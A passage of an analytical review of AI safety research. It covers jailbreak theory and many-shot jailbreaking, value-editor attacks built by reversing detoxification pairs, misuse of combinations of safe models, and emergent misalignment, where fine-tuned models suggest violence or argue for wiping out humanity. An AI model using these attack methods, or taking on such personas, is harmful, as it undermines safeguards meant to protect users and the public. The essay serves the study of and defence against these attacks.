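Wolf and colleagues call these results preliminary. They present it as good news that, other things being equal, a better-aligned model needs a longer prompt to make it misbehave, and they leave it as an "open conjecture" that alignment makes bad behaviour more accessible. West and Aydin cite the same work as theoretical and empirical evidence of a catch-22, in which every step towards zero misalignment also makes the model better at distinguishing good from bad, and so makes jailbreaks more effective. This claim is too strong, because the theorem shows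 only what would follow if β rose enough, and the evidence that it rises is one confounded comparison.

### What the theorem assumes

The mixture itself is a weak assumption, because any probability distribution can be split into two parts. The stronger assumption is that P₋ behaves badly after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes. Few sources of training text meet these conditions, since even a hostile forum has some polite threads.

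According to the paper's abstract, the result covers any behaviour with a finite probability, within the limits of the framework. Those limits exclude, for example, a model that writes a harmful sentence once in a million sentences, at random and regardless of what came before. No prompt can amplify this behaviour, even though its probability is above zero. The model would write ten harmful sentences in a row with a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, so a part of it that always wrote harmful sentences could have a weight of at most 10⁻⁶⁰. That maximum would shrink to zero as the text grew, so the theorem does not apply. A jailbreak amplifies a lasting pattern of behaviour, so a developer could in principle make progress by breaking up the pattern without eliminating every bad sentence.

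If α is exactly zero, log 1/α is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. Standard training, at least in its idealised form, won't reduce α to zero, since reweighting by an exponential never makes an answer impossible. But a very small α could be enough to make the guarantee useless in practice, because the guaranteed prompt could be longer than a model can process. With β at 5 and log 1/α at 100,000, that prompt would have about 20,000 sentences.

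Wolf and colleagues also consider a weaker condition, in which the evidence from each sentence shrinks in proportion to 1/n^η as the prompt grows, with η between 0 and 1. The total evidence still grows without limit, so a long enough prompt still exists. But if η is 0.5, the guaranteed length in the first example rises from 4.7 sentences to about 22.

In the theorem, an attack succeeds if the next sentence is bad on average. The hand classification likewise counted only the first sentence of each answer, so a model that said something disagreeable and then took it back would have failed the test. The behaviours were opinions and attitudes, so the experiment is more relevant to value inversion than to refusal removal. It does not show that a model would give competent help with a harmful request.

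The theorem also covers only the model itself, with its weights fixed. A developer can retrain a model after learning of an attack, or have a separate filter check prompts and answers. The closest thing to a filter in the theory is choosing the best of n answers, but this method must return an answer even if all n are bad, while a real filter can return nothing.

### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

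When Wolf and colleagues did their experiments, few models could process very long prompts. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, used larger context windows to fill prompts with invented dialogues in which an assistant behaves badly, followed by a new question. With five examples the attack never worked on Claude 2.0, but with 256 it worked consistently. About 128 examples were enough to make GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Claude 2.0 give malevolent answers to yes-or-no questions about personality.

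The negative log-probability of a harmful answer followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

−log P(harmful answer) = C · n⁻ˢ + K

C sets the starting level, s is how fast the model learns from the examples, and K is the level approached as the number of examples grows. The change can look abrupt. If C is 10, s is 0.5 and K is zero, the probability rises from 0.005% with one example to 0.7% with four, 8% with 16 and 54% with 256. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same kind of power law for Llama 3.1 8B.

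The examples also affected answers to harmless questions. In one test, they showed an assistant insulting people, and Claude almost always did the same. The examples did not have to match the final question's topic, provided they were varied. Examples about discrimination alone failed to produce deceptive answers, but a mixture of every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. This fits the idea that the model infers a general character from the prompt and does not just copy answers to similar questions.

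Anil and colleagues measured the power law at several points during alignment training. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made a harmful answer to a short prompt less likely, but neither reduced s, so a long enough prompt could still elicit one. Training the model specifically to resist many-shot prompts did not prevent harmful answers to long enough ones either.

This supports Wolf and colleagues' main point, that making a behaviour rare does not make it unreachable. It does not support their conjecture, which requires alignment training to speed up learning from the prompt. Anil and colleagues say that s did not fall, which doesn't rule out a rise. In their results, more alignment training mostly increased the number of examples the attacker needed.

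### Does training change the prior or the evidence?

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tested the distinction between α and β more directly. They derived a formula for how an ideal Bayesian learner would respond to a growing number of examples, with separate terms for the prior probability of each behaviour and for how well the examples match it. They fitted this formula to the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that alignment had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not reduced how readily the model picked it up from examples.

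Even a much lower prior can add only a few examples to the number a jailbreak needs. Suppose each example is nine times as likely under the harmful behaviour as under the normal one. If training cuts the odds of the harmful behaviour from one in a thousand to one in a million, the number of examples needed to reach even odds rises only from 3.1 to 6.3.

Arora and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on text from five artificial sources and then fine-tuned them on one. A little fine-tuning strongly changed the models' prior for each source but left their knowledge of it intact, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before the other sources stopped reappearing. When the researchers fitted each formula to the first 5% of the data, the Bayesian one best predicted the later part of the curves. But it described whole curves no better than simpler formulas did, so the good fit alone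 does not prove that the models work this way.

The same account can cover steering. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, while adding a steering vector of strength m. Their model of the result is

log odds of the persona = a · m + b + c · N¹⁻ᶯ

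where N is the number of examples, b is the starting level, and a and c are the strengths of the two interventions. The exponent means that later examples add less evidence than earlier ones, which is the weaker condition that Wolf and colleagues had considered. If b is −8, c is 2 and η is 0.5, the model adopts the persona after 16 examples. Steering that adds 4 to the log odds reduces this to four examples.

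The formula closely matched held-out results, and its predicted flip points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. Two of West and Aydin's three routes may therefore act on the same quantity inside a model. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to average answers to yes-or-no questions, and some other models hardly responded to steering. The researchers also did not compare aligned models with base models, so their results can't show whether alignment makes the flip come sooner.

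### Looking for the two parts in current models

Earlier work had mostly left the mixture picture untested on real models, as Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. They recorded the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images, while it answered after different sets of examples. They then fitted statistical models with one to four clusters to these activations. Two clusters gave the best balance between fit and simplicity, scoring 96,813 (lower is better), against 100,988 for one cluster and 100,323 for three.

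The two clusters give some support for two modes of behaviour but do not confirm them. The researchers had varied the prompts between safe and harmful examples, and any model that mostly either refuses or complies would be expected to produce two clusters. Clusters of activations are also not the same as two probability distributions over text.

They also measured how often attacks succeeded as the number of harmful examples grew. These are the percentages for four of their seven models when the examples were in text:

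| Model | No examples | 4 examples | 8 examples | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8 | 29.2 | 35.7 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 19.3 | 37.6 | 40.1 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 20.8 | 40.6 | 49.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.0 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 71.6 |

The attacks also involved small adversarial changes to the text, so the trend matters more than the exact rates. For GPT-5.4, the first four examples raised the log odds of success by 1.2, the next four by 0.3 and the last four by 0.5. These steps would be equal under the simplest version of the theory, in which every example carries equal weight and each mode always behaves in its own way. The later steps were smaller than the first, which is closer to what Bigelow and colleagues found.

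The seven models ranked in the same order for resistance with 12 examples as with none. This is the opposite of what the strong claim would suggest, but it is weak evidence because the models differ in many ways besides alignment, and resistance to attack is only one part of being well aligned.

Zhang and colleagues assume that alignment never reduces the weight of the harmful mode to zero. *Mission Impossible* (2024), another statistical theory of jailbreaks, likewise assumes that harmful outputs learned in pre-training survive alignment. The agreement between the two theories is therefore not evidence that alignment cannot remove harmful behaviour completely.

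Other researchers explain the same attacks without assuming two modes. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) treats a long series of examples as a kind of temporary fine-tuning, which makes the model drift away from its trained behaviour as it reads. It proposes a single fixed safe example as a defence. If one safe example can offset hundreds of harmful ones, a theory that adds up the evidence from each example with equal weight must be wrong, although a theory that weights examples unequally could still be right.

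Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, traces the vulnerability to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, which also accounts for much of language models' usefulness. Anil and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. They found the same kind of power law in tasks unrelated to safety, and larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples, including harmful ones. A developer's newest model is often both more capable and better aligned than the last, so if long jailbreak prompts worked better on it, its greater capability alone could explain why.

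## Rewriting an aligned model's answers to express other values

In the third route that West and Aydin describe, the aligned model answers as usual, and a second model, the value editor, rewrites the answer to express different values while changing as little else as possible. This route does not alter the activations or the prompt. West and Aydin sketched it but did not build or test an editor.

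If π is the aligned model and E is the editor, the probability that a user who asks x ends up reading the text z is

P(z | x) = sum over all possible answers y of π(y | x) · E(z | x, y)

Alignment training changes only π, while the attacker controls E.

### Reading the pairs backwards

An editor model learns from pairs of texts, one with the original values and one with the new ones. The aligned model could write these pairs, but it may refuse to write the text with the new values. In West and Aydin's example, ChatGPT refuses to rewrite a neutral sentence about Putin starting a military operation in Ukraine so that it justifies the attack. But it complies when asked to remove the justification from a sentence that says Putin was provoked, and returns the neutral sentence. An attacker can collect many of these pairs, swap the input and output, and train an editor to turn neutral sentences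 into slanted ones. The attacker sets the editor's values by choosing the slanted texts, and never has to explain those values to the aligned model.

West's research group had used a similar trick on a task that was difficult rather than forbidden. In *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation*, Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues (2023) wanted examples of texts paired with structured lists of the facts in them. Language models were bad at extracting the lists, so the researchers started from lists and had a model write texts to fit them. Small models trained on 1.8 million of these examples to extract the lists from the texts beat earlier models of the same size by 57 points out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure.

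*Getting Serious about Humor* (Horvitz, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which West co-wrote, found a similar asymmetry with jokes. The researchers trained classifiers to tell satirical headlines from serious ones. Training on real satire and people's serious rewrites of it gave 80.3% accuracy. Accuracy was 76.5% when GPT-4 wrote the serious versions, but only 69.5% when it wrote the satire. The researchers also noticed that GPT-4 often refused to write jokes on offensive topics but easily removed the humour and offensiveness from existing ones. They warned that people could use the resulting pairs of offensive and cleaned-up text to train a model to write offensive jokes, which is essentially West and Aydin's argument.

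Separate studies of abusive language have tested rewriting in both directions. In *SynthDetoxM*, Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025) had open models clean up toxic comments in four languages, producing 16,000 pairs. Models trained on these pairs were better at removing toxicity than models trained on an existing set of human rewrites, even with equal amounts of data. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) had models make harmless sentences toxic. The resulting pairs were worse training data than human ones in every comparison. The models had relied on too few insults, and one used a single expletive more than 15,000 times.

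Pletenev and colleagues had already disabled refusal in their models, so refusal can't explain the poor results. The models were worse than people at writing abuse. This gives an attacker a second reason to start from harmful texts that people wrote and have a model write the harmless half.

None of these teams trained an editor to work in the harmful direction. Their results make West and Aydin's supply of training pairs plausible, but the editor might still work poorly because cleaning a text removes information. In the Ukraine example, the neutral sentence no longer mentions any provocation. Sentences that blame different provocations could all lead to the same neutral one, so an editor that reverses the process has to choose a provocation or invent one. It would often have to add claims, which makes it hard to change only the values.

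### A working rewriter for ten values

*VISA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a working value editor, a system built at Peking University for personalising chatbots. The system represents the values in an answer as ten scores, each from −1 (opposes) to +1 (promotes). The ten values come from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and include security, achievement, tradition and benevolence.

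VISA has three parts. A detector scores the original answer. A translator turns an instruction, such as a request for a more conservative tone, into a change in the scores. Adding the change to the original scores gives the target. The third part, a rewriter based on the small model Qwen3-4B, then produces the new answer. Chen and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = [cosine(new scores, target scores) + 1] + consistency

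The first term is highest when the new scores point in the same direction as the target. Consistency, scored from 0 to 1, measures whether the old and new answers follow from each other, so the rewriter loses reward if it drops or invents facts.

The researchers built a dataset of 45,442 examples from real conversations and compared the trained rewriter with larger models that they only prompted:

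| Rewriter | Consistency | Value similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.234 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained (VISA) | 0.873 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple prompt | 0.841 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 0.783 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, simple prompt | 0.613 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, detailed rules | 0.493 | 0.76 |

Training mostly taught the small model to keep the content of the original answers. Its consistency rose a lot, slightly exceeding that of GPT-4o-mini, the best prompted model, while its value similarity rose only from 0.67 to 0.71. Gemini got closer to the target values but changed far more of the content. The small model's lead over GPT-4o-mini may not be stable, since its consistency was only 0.760 in another comparison in the same paper.

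Even the score of 0.71 is weak evidence about inversion, because most of the targets were close to the original answers. In the training data, a typical value stayed the same in more than half of the examples, and scores that opposed a value were rare. Suppose an answer scores (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0) on four values and the target is (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The unedited answer has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the target. If the target were the exact opposite of the original, the similarity would start at −1. Chen and colleagues do not report how the unedited answers score, so it is unclear how much of the 0.71 comes from the rewriting. The untrained Qwen reached 0.67 while losing most of the meaning, which suggests that a fairly high score is easy to get.

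The rewriter is also instructed not to change the core advice. If the original answer recommends buying a share, the new one must too, and can only present the purchase as ambitious or prudent. Inverting a model's values would often mean giving the opposite advice. VISA is therefore good evidence that a small model can change an answer's emphasis while keeping its facts, but weak evidence that one could reverse what the answer says.

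Political slant is closer to West and Aydin's example. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) describes a fine-tuned model that rewrites neutral news articles for left-leaning readers, and notes that the same approach could produce right-leaning versions. According to the security company Recorded Future (2024), a Russian influence network called CopyCop very likely did something similar, copying articles from legitimate outlets and using generative AI to add partisan bias. The published articles contained traces of the likely prompts. CopyCop starts from journalists' work instead of a chatbot's answers and seems to rely on prompts rather than a specially trained editor, but it shows that people find this kind of rewriting useful. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports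 that the network has more than 300 websites.

### What the editor gains from the stronger model

A model that edits answers can be much smaller than the model that wrote them. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small models to improve other models' answers. One with 7 billion parameters made GPT-4's answers 26.9% more harmless and 17.5% more helpful by their measures, without access to GPT-4's weights. They argue that an editor needs less capacity because it only has to learn how to change an answer, not how to answer the question. They acknowledge that, in theory, someone could use their dataset to train a harmful assistant.

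The corrector's size made little difference to these corrections. Averaged over 11 models and two tests, a corrector with 2 billion parameters improved harmlessness by about 22%, and one with 13 billion by about 26%. Size mattered much more in VISA, where Chen and colleagues counted a rewrite as successful if it came reasonably close to the target values and met a low threshold for consistency. A trained rewriter with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 16% of the time, one with 4 billion 50% and one with 8 billion 65%. This may be because making an answer safer is easier than moving it towards an arbitrary set of values.

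The editor's operator pays only for the stronger model's answers but gets the benefit of its knowledge, reasoning and style. West and Aydin call this "lazy evil". They imagine an autocratic state that can't afford to train its own chatbot, so it runs a website that forwards questions to a foreign one and edits the replies. Most questions people ask a chatbot have nothing to do with politics, and the editor could pass on the answers to those unchanged.

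If the aligned model's answer y is a refusal, E(z | x, y) depends on little more than the question x, and the editor has to answer from its own knowledge. A value editor is therefore poorly suited to removing refusals. It is better suited to topics on which the aligned model answers fully, but from a point of view the attacker considers wrong. Even there, the aligned model's facts may support its original view, and the weaker editor then has to supply the arguments for the opposite one.

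### Whether better alignment produces better editors

West and Aydin argue that a better-aligned model will turn bad texts into good ones more readily and more precisely, because it was trained to do this kind of thing. Better pairs should then produce a better editor. This is plausible up to a point, since an editor would learn very little from pairs made by a model that overlooks half of the bias in a text.

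But precise rewriting may depend more on a model's general ability than on its alignment. Horvitz and colleagues tested two versions of the same small model, Mistral 7B: the base model and one with extra training to follow instructions. One type of classifier was right 70.7% of the time with the base model's serious headlines, 70.9% with the other version's and 76.5% with GPT-4's. For a second type, the figures were 61.7%, 64.7% and 69.9%. The two Mistrals thus differed less from each other than either did from GPT-4. This is only a hint, because humour is not a value and following instructions is only part of alignment.

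Alignment can also make a model less useful for producing pairs, because a model that always refuses to rewrite toxic text produces none. Moskovskiy and colleagues asked models to make toxic text harmless and had to filter out the refusals.

A more basic objection to the claim is that a poorly aligned model would write the slanted text when asked, so nobody would need an editor. With a well-aligned model, the attacker has to collect harmful texts, have them cleaned, train a second model and run it on every answer. The strong claim holds only if all of this is easier than asking a poorly aligned model directly, which seems unlikely. West and Aydin have a much better case that alignment training offers little protection against an editor.

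Researchers could test West and Aydin's claim with copies of one model saved at successive stages of alignment training. Each copy would remove the slant from the same texts, and the researchers would train otherwise identical editors to turn each copy's cleaned texts back into the slanted originals. The claim would hold if later copies produced better editors, even after accounting for differences in general ability.

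### Safe models in unsafe combinations

A value editor is one case of a broader problem, the misuse of models in combination. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) by pairing a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that refuses less. The capable model did difficult but harmless work, and the weaker one used the results to complete a harmful task. On one set of programming tasks, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded 43% of the time together, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone.

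That was the largest gain. Mixtral, another weak model, succeeded on 25% of the tasks alone and 31% with Opus. A language model wrote the tasks and GPT-4 judged the results, so the exact rates are uncertain. Jones and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models improve, but their evidence for this is mixed. Replacing the smallest Claude 3 model with the largest raised Llama's success rate only from 39% to 43%.

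Developers usually test whether a model is dangerous by itself, and each model in such a pair could pass. The capable model never produces anything harmful, so even perfect refusal training would not change the result. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend testing models in combination, and repeating the tests after release, because each new model can be paired with existing ones. Their experiments don't support the alignment paradox, though, because the capable model was useful for its ability, and nothing suggests that better alignment made it more useful.

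### What the provider can do

Further training of the aligned model can't stop an editor from rewriting its answers, because an ordinary question looks the same whether or not somebody will edit the answer. The developer could make the answers useless to the editor only by making them worse for everyone who asks that question. At most, training could make the pairs harder to collect by teaching the model to refuse to clean up slanted or abusive text, but the model would then also refuse moderators and newspaper editors who have good reasons to ask.

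A model's provider can detect patterns that don't show in a single request, such as one account asking many thousands of times to tone down propaganda. A website like the one West and Aydin imagine would send many people's questions through a few accounts, which the provider could limit, investigate or close. The provider could also verify the identity of its largest customers and forbid them to train other models on its model's answers, a practice that causes separate problems when those other models have no safeguards. These measures would make an editor more expensive to run, but they would probably miss some careful operators.

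A provider could also attach a digital signature to each answer, which would no longer match the text if anyone changed a word. This would help readers who know where the answer came from and check the signature, but not visitors to a website that presents the edited answers as its own.

All of these measures work only if the operator needs that provider's model. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* reports that CopyCop now likely writes its articles with two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which it runs itself, so there is no account for a provider to close.

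## Misaligned training data written by aligned models

A model fine-tuned on misaligned examples produces misaligned answers without a value editor to rewrite each one. An aligned model will often write these examples. A model that would not give a patient dangerous advice may still write examples of it on request, since people need wrong answers for legitimate purposes such as testing medical students. Supervised fine-tuning works the same way regardless of who wrote the answers or why.

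Some training examples, such as racist answers, express the unwanted values openly. Others contain only one narrow fault, such as insecure code, but a model trained on them also misbehaves on other subjects. Even harmless examples can pass on the skills of the model that wrote them to a model without safeguards.

### Openly bad examples

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) used two large models, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.6, to write racist questions and answers about photographs of faces. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that reads images and text, on 1,500 of these examples. They asked it 250 unrelated questions about pictures, and a judge model rated the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning raised the average score from 1.4 to 70.7. On 150 questions without pictures, the fine-tuned model scored 41.2.

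These averages overstate how badly the model usually behaved, because the researchers drew three answers to each question and counted only the worst. The researchers also describe the new answers as stereotypical, so some of the spread may just be the trained prejudice applied to new pictures. People can also spot openly racist data before training more easily than data with a narrow technical fault.

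### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment with data of this kind and reported it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which *Nature* published in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. According to Wang and colleagues, the data came from an earlier dataset by Hubinger and colleagues, and a language model prompted to be wrong had written the answers. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned GPT-4o suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity.

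According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), it did this in about 20% of its answers to eight questions. But Betley and colleagues had picked those eight after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is a fairer estimate.

Betley and colleagues also trained open models, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open programming model. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The second control matters more because it shows that security holes alone do not cause the effect, and that the model has to learn to give insecure code to users who did not ask for it.

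In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Claude or GPT-4o wrote this data, and the finance and sports sets contain 6,000 examples each. Turner and colleagues trained models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A model with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. The advice therefore had a larger effect on a fairly small model than the insecure code did on GPT-4o.

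They also showed how small the change to the weights can be. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original matrix W as it is and trains a small addition to it. In the smallest version, the addition consists of two vectors, a and b, and an input t produces

W t + s · (a · t) b

where s is a fixed scale. Whatever the input, the addition moves the output along b, and only the amount varies. This is close to a steering vector whose strength depends on the text, so it is less surprising that Cao and colleagues could produce harmful answers by steering alone.

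Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the data they used to misalign it. The model wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and gave each question a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on the correct answers did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The scoring may partly explain this difference, because it counted absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers.

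Training on mistakes made by people was much less harmful. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on low-quality human answers to mathematics questions and on 6,000 vulnerable functions from real software projects. As long as the model stayed coherent, less than 1% of its answers were misaligned. A model asked to be wrong may make more consistent errors than people who are trying to be right, and a model fine-tuned on those errors could learn the pattern.

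A model can also become misaligned without anyone writing bad answers in advance. Wang and colleagues showed this by using reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. The reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example. The researchers take this as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

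### How often other researchers find it

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. For most models, they trained one copy on insecure code and another on secure code. The copies then completed 240 unfinished sentences, with no request for anything harmful. One sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed it by describing the end of the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described a murder.

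Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect is the average rating of the secure copy minus that of the insecure copy. Only two models showed a statistically significant effect in both runs, and three others did in one:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Effect, first run | Effect, second run | Coding task learned before misalignment appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
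| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 93% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 97% and 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 99% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 100% |

The result for GPT-4o replicated, although the effect was smaller than in the original study. On the same eight questions, 7.5% of the insecure copy's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% for the secure copy.

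The last column of the table comes from copies of the models saved during training. The researchers found the latest copy that was not significantly less aligned than its secure counterpart and measured how much of the task, writing insecure code, it had learned. In five of the seven affected runs, it had learned at least 90%. Stopping early would therefore usually have avoided the effect with little loss of skill. OpenAI does not provide intermediate copies of GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate reduced the effect from 2.38 to 0.56 points and kept 97.7% of the skill.

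"Not significantly less aligned" is a weak definition of safe, since a rare but serious fault could easily go undetected in 720 completions. Early stopping also only helps people who want to avoid misalignment, because someone who wants a malevolent model can continue training.

The effects of training on bad medical advice were harder to contain. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after 39% of the training, and none could learn 90% of the task before that. The result is partly circular, as Schreiber and Goldstein recognise, because reckless medical advice overlaps with test questions about harm and safety. But seven of the models also became less truthful on a separate test, usually later in training.

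They found that larger models were more susceptible to insecure code, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models, and that the effect was consistent only above 200 billion parameters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, leaving out test questions from the subject of the training data. They measured the change in each behaviour as

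shift = (rate after training − rate before training) / (1 − rate before training)

so an increase from 0.60 to 0.80 counts as a shift of 0.5, half of the possible increase. Averaged over all datasets and behaviours, the shift was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points in tests of ability, so it may have given some of its bad answers out of incompetence. The tiny shift in Qwen3.8 may come from the training method, which left much of that model's unusual architecture unchanged.

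The two studies conflict less than it seems, because none of Domingues and colleagues' models had more than 70 billion parameters. After training on insecure code, their models gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions at an average rate of 0.00, which fits what Schreiber and Goldstein found in models of that size. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), however, reports that OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The content of the training data seems to matter more than model size, at least for models this small.

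The format of the training data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. Ordinary insecure code still had substantial effects in four models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, whose answers to everyday questions averaged 27.7 out of 100 for "evilness". The other two teams got near-zero results, and differences in training or in the judges may explain the discrepancy.

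A model's behaviour can also change even if its rate on eight questions is zero. After training on insecure code, Domingues and colleagues' models shifted by an average of 0.18 in discrimination, but this did not appear in the usual score. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour.

### An inverted value system or a role

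A model with inverted values would favour whatever its developers had trained it to avoid. Most emergently misaligned models instead give aligned answers most of the time. They also still refuse harmful requests, which makes emergent misalignment very different from refusal removal. Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure copy of GPT-4o refused 98.1% of the requests in StrongREJECT, against 99.0% for the secure copy, and Rao and colleagues saw no strong effect on that test either. Some of Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models did worse, but none came close to complying with every request.

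Wang and colleagues think the model has picked up a role. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning and found a feature that became more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed the behaviour. After o3-mini was trained with rewards for bad answers, it sometimes mentioned such a role in its written reasoning, for instance a "bad boy persona".

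Narrow data could have this effect if a model is treated as a mixture of characters, as Wolf and colleagues did for jailbreaks. Suppose a malicious character would slip a security hole into someone's code half of the time, and a normal assistant 1% of the time. The malicious character is then 50 times as likely to write an insecure answer, so a learner that follows Bayes' rule would multiply that character's odds by 50 after seeing one. If the user has asked for insecure code to use in a class, both characters would write it and the odds would stay about the same, which matches Betley and colleagues' control. However, fine-tuning does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, and a model could also learn to write insecure code without taking on a character.

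The role does not depend on safety training either. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong advice, a version that had never learned to refuse became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Schreiber and Goldstein's table includes two base models, which had no alignment training to invert. Both were affected, but each in only one run.

Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general evil persona. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded an aligned model's activations for 822 everyday questions and for the prompts in the training data. For each question they computed

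distance = 1 − cosine(activation for the question, average activation for the training prompts)

After fine-tuning, the model gave its most malicious answers to questions with a short distance. The correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. If the model had become evil in general, the distance should not have mattered much. For models that were merely told to act evil, the average correlation was −0.08.

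The averages make that comparison look clearer than it is. The −0.08 is an average over four models whose correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and for OLMo the evil prompt produced as strong a pattern as fine-tuning did. The researchers also averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the best result, and both choices tend to raise a correlation. Still, the pattern held across many layers, and it is good evidence that the misbehaviour fades as questions get further from the training data.

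Another of their experiments is evidence against a single direction for misalignment. A copy of OLMo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Deleting the misalignment direction computed from that copy reduced the rate to 1.3%, but deleting the direction computed from a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

Misaligned models also vary in how they describe themselves. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful, and that these ratings shifted again after corrective training. But in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), only models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice identified as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers and described themselves as aligned.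 These findings fit several partial roles, each tied to its training data, better than they fit a single evil character, and they fit an inverted value system worst.

How quickly a model recovers could in principle help show whether it had adopted a role or a new set of values, since a role should be easier to drop. Wang and colleagues continued training their insecure-code GPT-4o on secure code, and after 35 steps only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5%. Rao and colleagues at first found that 40 examples of safe financial advice were enough to realign Qwen2.5-14B, and that further bad advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues' result may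 have a different cause, but fast recovery is weaker evidence for a shallow role than it first appeared.

### Diluted, screened and harmless data

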